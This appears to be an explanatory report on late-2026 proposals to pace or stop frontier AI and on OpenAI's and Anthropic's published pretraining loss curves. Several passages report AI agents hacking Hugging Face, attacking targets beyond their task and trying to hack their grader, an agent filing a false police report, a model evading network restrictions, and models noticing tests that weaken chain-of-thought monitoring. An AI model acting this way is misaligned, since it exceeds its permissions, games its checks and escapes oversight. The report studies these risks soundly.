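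Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because models had become better at helping to build their successors. He argues that this process, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. AI can speed up safety research too, but some of the work has to wait for people. Outside reviewers need time to examine a model, and legislators need much longer to respond to their findings.

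His second reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei accepts that the damage was minimal, but he worries about a group of agents that is just as badly aligned and more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast with no calculation behind it. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he doesn't treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

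His plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support, because they raise legal problems.
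3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the alignment of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behavior that researchers need to understand, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

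This argument is stronger for alignment research than for rules. Labs spent much of 2026 working out how to admit outside evaluators, document the safety of a training run and stop one quickly. They could have started this work in 2023, because it didn't require a model capable of deception.

Several of Amodei's rivals welcomed the essay. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Parekh adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed and the response from Washington was that it was a hoax.

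### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
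3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.
5. The agency blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match.

In September he had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. By November he preferred thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train, and calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Under such a law, a lab might no longer be able to decide for itself whether to start a larger run.

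Amodei wants the government to follow a defined process, so that it doesn't make arbitrary or secretive judgments. Lifland, who supports the first three principles, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block a model, because he thinks trusting the companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits would be worse.

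Under the outline, states could also set stricter rules than a federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal, published eight days before Amodei's second essay, relies on agreement among developers. He expects new and transformative abilities when base models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, which is computer code. Code is much easier to predict than web pages, so this loss is far below the loss of about 1.8 in the earlier worked example.

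Pachocki uses loss mainly because he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and "we may not be testing for them today". A lab can't write a test for an ability nobody has thought of, but it can measure the loss of any base model. He also expects some current safety methods to get worse as models improve. Models will more often recognize that someone is testing them, and monitoring their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, will probably become less reliable.

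He therefore asks developers to agree on how to evaluate models in this range, and how to challenge the safety case for them, by the time a lab first uses them. He also asks developers to stay below a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach an agreed milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit.

The proposal is a conditional halt, so it is closer to stopping than the word "pacing" suggests. A lab that reached the limit before researchers reached the milestone would have to wait, however long that took. But Pachocki did not give a figure for the first limit, and the proposal has no enforcer. If one developer refused to sign, the others would have to decide whether to stay below the limit anyway.

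Thezvi records that Altman called the publication OpenAI's most important in a while, and that Ajeya Cotra of METR described loss as a natural measure to build limits around. Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability. Critics have questioned whether limits on loss would work, partly because such limits don't cover later training. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised a problem with comparisons between labs. He wrote in the comments that, with so much uncertainty and risk, the right first step is to stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

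Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman said the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grew, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Parekh notes that, unlike Amodei, they propose no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement.

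### Calls to stop

The first famous call for a halt came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, the signatories asked all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree.

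No major lab announced a pause in response to the letter. That April, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. Musk started his own AI company the same year. The letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI could have complied fully while continuing to sell GPT-4.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organized in October 2025, calls for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, would lift the ban only when there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

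The statement would allow a lab to keep training larger models as long as none was superintelligent. A regulator would struggle to apply that limit to a particular training run, because nobody can reliably forecast a model's abilities from its size or expected loss. A cautious regulator would have to set the limit well below superintelligence, and signatories might disagree about how far below.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much wider ban. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training shapes a model's behavior without giving developers control over the goals it ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugary food supplied energy. People then invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy. They argue that a superintelligence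 whose goals were slightly off in a similar way would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect.

Their next step separates them most clearly from Amodei. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can't make a superintelligence safe in the usual way, by watching it fail and fixing the fault, because its first serious failure would leave nobody to make the repair. They compare the task to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Studying weaker models would help only if the lessons still applied to a much stronger one.

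Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose an international treaty under which countries would monitor advanced chips and ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build. They suggest that the limit on unmonitored chips could be as low as eight of the best from 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, 256 times that limit. The treaty would have no fixed end date, and its members would have to be willing to enforce it against countries that refused to join.

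In November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to do part of this, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape, then describes other cases in which AI agents acted without human control, including one in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe.

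The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). When they filed, no court had ruled on their claims and no defendant had responded.

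The plaintiffs' case will be hard to win. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, and the plaintiffs are asking a single state judge to restrain a large part of the AI industry. Even if they win, the order will bind only the companies they sued. The suit may also make executives less willing to talk about the risks in public, since a plaintiff can quote them.

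| Proposal | What it would stop or limit | For whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety; early use of new models in capability research | Companies at or near the frontier, wherever the law applies | Until safety and security match the model's abilities; at first 60 to 90 days for research use |
| Pachocki | Development past a common limit on loss and other measures | Frontier developers that agree to it | Until monitoring and understanding reach a set milestone |
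| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All labs | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Frontier training and research that makes it cheaper | All countries | No fixed date |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Developing or deploying more capable systems; autonomous AI research | The companies sued | Until the court lifts or changes its order |

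### How much time safety needs

Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. He argues that careful training, inspection and safeguards change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks worse, but complains that Amodei asserts care will be enough without arguing for it.

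Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, not one or two. He doesn't expect researchers to know soon, with high confidence, how to align it, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is far shorter than the time he thinks is needed, so he concludes that the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down on its own.

Nobody has a schedule for solving alignment, so the published evidence can't settle whether two years would be enough, but it does show that present methods are unreliable. In September, an OpenAI model looked for a way around its network restrictions even though its training had penalized that kind of behavior. Amodei can cite this as a failure that researchers can now study and fix, while to Yudkowsky and Soares it can serve as evidence that training didn't produce what the developers wanted. An important test will be whether the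 fixes keep working in more capable models.

Amodei's proposals may also yield less time than he wants. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put his waiting period into a forecasting model built by Lifland's group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delayed it by 37 days. If longer waits keep adding delay at the same rate, a wait of about six months would gain a year. An agency could impose that wait under Amodei's fourth principle, and his capability thresholds might add more delay, but a legislature would have to create the agency first.

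### Whether stopping is possible

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Advocates of a stop most directly dispute the third. They argue that if nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, democratic countries gain nothing by building it first, and the benefits never arrive.

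Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the point about authoritarian states. Their treaty would bind China as well as the United States, and they argue that China's leaders have the same reason as everyone else not to want a machine that would kill them. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on those leaders accepting the book's argument about the danger. Leaders who thought the risk was small would see the treaty as a way to keep their country behind.

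Amodei's third step also needs Chinese cooperation, and he welcomed a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Slowing down and stopping therefore both require a way to verify compliance, though missing a violation would be more serious under a stop. A country that secretly broke an agreement to go slowly might gain a few months on the others. If everyone else had stopped for years, a country that secretly continued could gain a lead that nobody could close.

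Both camps worry about fully automated AI research. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The nonprofits want the court to forbid AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research on more capable systems. A rule against fully automated AI research could therefore win support from both camps, although they disagree about almost everything else in this debate and would argue about how much human involvement was enough.

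### Who should set the pace

A company competing to lead in AI has a poor claim to decide how fast the technology should advance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In Karpf's view, each of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any that got in its way.

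Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

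Outside evaluators have already been somewhat useful. METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems in the fall, but neither had the power to stop OpenAI from resuming training.

The November essay answers much of this criticism, because Amodei now asks for a law, compulsory access for evaluators and an agency that can block a training run. It doesn't settle who pays the evaluators. Until a law passes, Anthropic also still decides how long to wait before resuming. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's proposals, which leave enforcement to the developers.

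Amodei also accepts that one company can't do much on its own. Two of his three steps depend on other companies and governments, and he argues that coordination would let developers slow down without giving up their commercial position. The labs' record in 2026 fits that view, since they stopped some training voluntarily but only for weeks.

Advocates of stopping want someone other than the labs to decide. The nonprofits went to court, Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on a treaty, and the Statement on Superintelligence would give the public a veto. Amodei writes that society must have a say and that pacing would allow more time for public debate, but under his plan the labs would keep building more capable models during that debate.

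### Whether to work at a frontier lab

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded employees to quit. Gibson reports that a month earlier, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Bengio had already founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safe AI, so he could point to at least one other place to work.

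Bengio's advice conflicts with Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. That works only if people who care about safety want to work at a frontier lab. If they all followed Bengio's advice, the labs would have less reason to compete for them.

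The effect of leaving also depends on the job. A lab may slow down a little when it loses a researcher who makes models more capable, but if a safety researcher resigns, the next training run can start without delay, with one fewer person checking it. However, if a regulator or the lab's own rules required it to argue that it was ready to train a larger model, that would be harder to do without enough people to check its models.

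## Whether newer base models still predict text better

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence about whether pretraining was still improving. Journalists reported that it had stalled and lab leaders denied it, but the leading labs kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on November 22, and Anthropic did the same on December 4.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had excluded from their training data. Pachocki wrote that publishing the results would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned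 to the correct token.

| Base model behind | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years, with GPT-5.2 scoring about the same as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, but OpenAI's next models went back to GPT-4's level. According to thezvi, the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is more than three times the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

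Longer reasoning can't explain the 2026 drop in loss, because writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower it. Reinforcement learning (RL) can't explain the drop either, because RL comes after the stage OpenAI measured. That is also why o3 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4o, a much less capable model.

### How sharply the trend changed

In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. On these lines, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

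Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Cotra's group left the unreleased model out of its fit. That model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, or about two months of progress at the new pace, so including it would probably have made the second line a little steeper.

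The difference between the two slopes matters for Pachocki's proposed limits because he expects new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new pace and about a year and a half at the old one.

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the faster fall in loss, although such a change should show up somewhere in what the models can do. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses a long answer well can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has barely improved. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this ability before 2026 and more from pretraining since then, while the indexes, which let models write at length, rose steadily throughout.

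METR published this in a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and describes it only as a possible explanation. The explanation works only if gains from longer answers slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved people and chips from work on longer answers to pretraining. Researchers could test the idea by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should show a break in early 2026.

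### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan published losses for Anthropic's models going back to Claude 1. 机器之心 lists these values from the chart:

| Base model behind | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
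| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Fall 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The last of these is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. Its loss is 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, nearly as much as Anthropic's models improved from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

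Anthropic's curve turns downward in 2026 much more gently than OpenAI's, though 机器之心 describes the turn as sharp. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. The change is smaller among released models alone.

Even the doubling overstates the change, because the second period starts at one model's release date and ends with a model that hadn't been released. Anthropic's unreleased models have lower loss than its products. In August it already had one with nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. If Anthropic finished Mythos Preview three months before releasing it, for example, its loss has fallen by about 0.030 a year since then, one and a half times the earlier rate. METR also thinks that Anthropic's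 loss has fallen faster in 2026, but finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. It says this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Comparing the two labs

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 doesn't mean that it predicts code three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, because each lab used its own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than another's. The labs also report loss in different units, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The difference in units alone could account for a gap of this size. If a token of code averages 3.5 characters, a loss of 0.90 per token equals about 0.26 per character.

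oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes can be compared. Strictly, even a slope depends on the unit, so 0.156 a year at OpenAI and 0.043 at Anthropic aren't comparable as they stand. What one can compare is how much each lab's slope changed, and when. Percentage falls are also roughly comparable, because changing the unit multiplies every figure for a lab by about the same number.

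OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Fable 5.2 in the fall of 2026. The drop is 19% for both labs if each period ends with the lab's best unreleased model instead.

The two labs seem to have made about the same progress in two and a half years, but OpenAI made most of its in 2026. The match may be partly luck, since the unpredictable part of the loss probably differs between the two samples of code. If we start from March 2023 instead, Anthropic's loss has fallen by 24% and OpenAI's by 16%, although Claude 1 was weaker than GPT-4 and had more room to improve.

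### Whether the measurement is sound

OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. This matters less for comparing models, because they all predicted the same text, and an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. A bigger concern is that a small sample of one company's code may not represent text in general.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. One of his points is that labs now emphasize code more in training, so a model could get better at predicting code without getting much better at predicting anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but accepts that it could be.

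Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the point about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a third mixture, using only text that postdates the models' training data. Models with low loss on one kind of text generally had low loss on the others, so he concluded that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much.

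This is reassuring but doesn't settle the question for OpenAI's models. A trillion-parameter model will usually predict any text better than an 8-billion-parameter one, and that alone produces a strong correlation. A single lab could still have shifted its training toward code over the years and improved faster on code than on prose. Ivanov also found that the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets, and OpenAI's chart uses only one dataset.

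OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. In that case, unless OpenAI corrected for the change, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be an improvement of about 0.05, and the new tokenizer would account for some of the long flat stretch.

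The tokenizer is a much less likely explanation for the fall in 2026. OpenAI would have needed a new tokenizer that splits its code into 19% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761, whereas a larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the loss per character.

Other innocent changes can affect the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a lab might start training models for something other than predicting the next token. Kaplan notes that the loss also depends on how a lab lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. If OpenAI changed its final stage of pretraining in early 2026, that could explain some of the break. Newer models may also do better because their training data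 covers the programming libraries used in the test code, which GPT-4's data ended too early to include.

The small number of models is another weakness. METR fitted its two lines, which have four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), to about a dozen points. Some of those points aren't independent, because a lab often builds several products on one base model. GPT-4o and o1 probably have the same loss for that reason. With so few pretraining runs, one delayed release could move the break by months.

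Despite these problems, the fall in 2026 is very probably real, because most of the known flaws couldn't produce one so large and Anthropic's loss also fell that year on different code. The sevenfold ratio is much less certain, partly because it depends on how flat the earlier years really were. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test set for all the frontier labs, which would also allow the heights of their curves to be compared.

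### Larger runs or better methods

A lab that trains a larger model with the same methods moves down its existing scaling curve. If it finds better methods or data, the whole curve drops, and the same amount of computation produces a lower loss. These two kinds of improvement look alike on a chart of loss over time.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers an explanation that combines them. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding chips. It then solved its pretraining problems and used everything it had stored up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. There were then five or six months before GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest runs take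 three or four, so OpenAI had time for at least one more increase in size.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. The comparison with Anthropic supports it. If OpenAI had stored up two years of progress, its loss should have stayed flat and then caught up with that of a lab that had improved more steadily, and the percentages fit that pattern.

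Another possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Amodei argues, but he dates that acceleration to about the summer of 2026. METR's break comes in February, and the models released around then must have started training even earlier. AI research assistants are therefore a weak explanation for the start of the fall in OpenAI's loss, though they may have helped to keep it going. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. The loss should start falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog if gw is right, but keep falling quickly or fall even faster if AI is doing more and more of the research.

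We can't tell from OpenAI's published figures how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs, partly because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. With unchanged methods, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 70 times the computation if that minimum is 0.60, but about six times if it is 0.30. Both estimates use the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which may not hold for OpenAI's code.

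Plotting the same chart against training FLOP, as Raschka requested, would be a good start. If GPT-6.2 used little more computation than GPT-4, most of the improvement must have come from better methods. If it used 50 times as much, the chart alone still wouldn't show how much the extra computation contributed, because the methods changed too.

The cleanest test would be to train a model with GPT-4's computation and GPT-6.2's methods. If it reached a loss of 0.80, the methods would account for 0.11 of the total fall of about 0.15, and the extra computation for the rest. Labs could get a first answer from the series of small models they already train before each large run, by publishing the loss curves from 2023 and 2026 together, measured on the same text. The gap between the curves at equal computation would show the effect of better methods, and the slope of each would show the return to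 size. The gap may grow or shrink at full scale, so labs would still need to check it against at least one large run.

### The reports that pretraining had stalled

The Wall Street Journal's December 2024 report on Orion and The Information's account of OpenAI's troubles a year later look largely right about OpenAI. Apart from GPT-4.5, its models' loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with cheaper models that predicted its code less well.

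GPT-4.5's loss also looks a little disappointing for a run that OpenAI planned as a tenfold increase over GPT-4. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times the computation removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. An OpenAI model has since reached 0.732, so the floor can't be higher than that, and at least 0.178 of GPT-4's loss was removable. The formula therefore predicts a drop of at least about 0.053, but GPT-4.5's loss was only about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. The change of tokenizer could account for the whole shortfall, and so could a smaller exponent for code. The GPT-4.5 team also said that loss was still following the team's predictions.

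OpenAI's base models improved more in 2026 than in the previous three years. It was therefore wrong to conclude from GPT-4.5 that base models couldn't get much better at predicting text, or from the reports, as many people did, that pretraining itself had reached its limit.

OpenAI's flat stretch seems to have been partly a choice. *The Open Road* (2025), a blog, reposted a social media summary of an interview with Łukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the original transformer paper. According to the summary, Kaiser said that scaling up pretraining still improved models, though it was at the top of its S-curve, where gains level off. He said that after ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI needed its chips to serve users, so it concentrated on smaller models that could do the same work at lower cost. He expected a lot more chips in 2026 and a return to very large models, which OpenAI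 would use to train smaller ones. This evidence is secondhand, but the summary appeared in November 2025, before the loss began to fall again, and its forecast of better pretraining in 2026 held up.

Anthropic's figures give even less support to the idea of a general stall. Its loss stayed at 0.279 for three models in a row, from June 2024 to February 2025, but had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026. Google hasn't published a comparable curve, but it reportedly improved its pretraining for Gemini 3 in late 2025, while OpenAI was still struggling. This also suggests that the problem was mostly specific to OpenAI.

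## How much of the gain in ability comes from scale

Two models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do. Labs raise ability with larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning (RL), more inference compute for each answer, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that reach the same result with less compute. These methods overlap, since the RL techniques behind the first reasoning models were algorithmic progress when researchers invented them and became another use for compute once labs scaled them up.

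### Models with the same loss and different abilities

In his December 2026 article, Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic adapted the index from the Epoch Capabilities Index and added many private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to an online reference entry titled *Epoch AI*. 机器之心 gives these values:

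| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
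| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses can be compared only within each company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the setup available to the public, so OpenAI's scores may be a little low.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months across three successive Sonnet models, with no change in loss. The first 2.9 of those points came with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which didn't reason at length, so better post-training can help even without longer answers.

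Lower loss helped too. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and neither model reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI therefore got 10 points from a much larger base model and 22 from RL and longer reasoning on a base model like GPT-4o's. To divide the credit between them, we would also need the score of a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's later training, but OpenAI never released such a model. If that model had scored 159, the two gains would add up. If it had scored 169, the larger base would have added 10 points without the later training and 20 with it, so there would be no single right answer to how much of the gain came from scale.

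A given fall in loss also doesn't always produce the same gain in ability. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have raised the score by about 50 points, even without any improvement in post-training, but the score rose by only 27. Part of GPT-4.5's advantage may have come from better post-training, or points may be harder to gain near the top of the index.

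### Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models

Ivanov also used his 19 open-weight models to estimate how much ability improves when loss stays the same. He fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × date

Ivanov found that among models whose base models predict text equally well, ability rose by an average of 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, from January 2025 to July 2026, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

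The other 48% reflects everything that lowered the loss, which can include cleaner data or a better network design as well as larger runs. The formula doesn't distinguish between them. The 52% includes everything that changed over time without affecting the loss, such as RL, longer reasoning and perhaps training on answers written by stronger closed models, which would let an open-weight developer gain ability that another company had paid to develop.

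The formula predicts the scores well, with an R² of 0.90, but a high R² is easier to get when the models differ so much in size. Ivanov got noticeably different results using only models from one lab, though still within his margins of error. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

The estimate includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-time jump when labs introduced long reasoning. Over the whole period since 2024, the share of progress that doesn't show up in loss is probably higher than 52%.

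### The acceleration in 2024

One of Epoch AI's estimates is that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The best score among models that don't reason at length has risen by 6 points a year. If 6 points were the rate without reasoning, reasoning would account for 8 of the 14 points, or 57%. But labs have put most of their effort into reasoning models since then, so other models would probably have improved faster if labs had kept concentrating on them.

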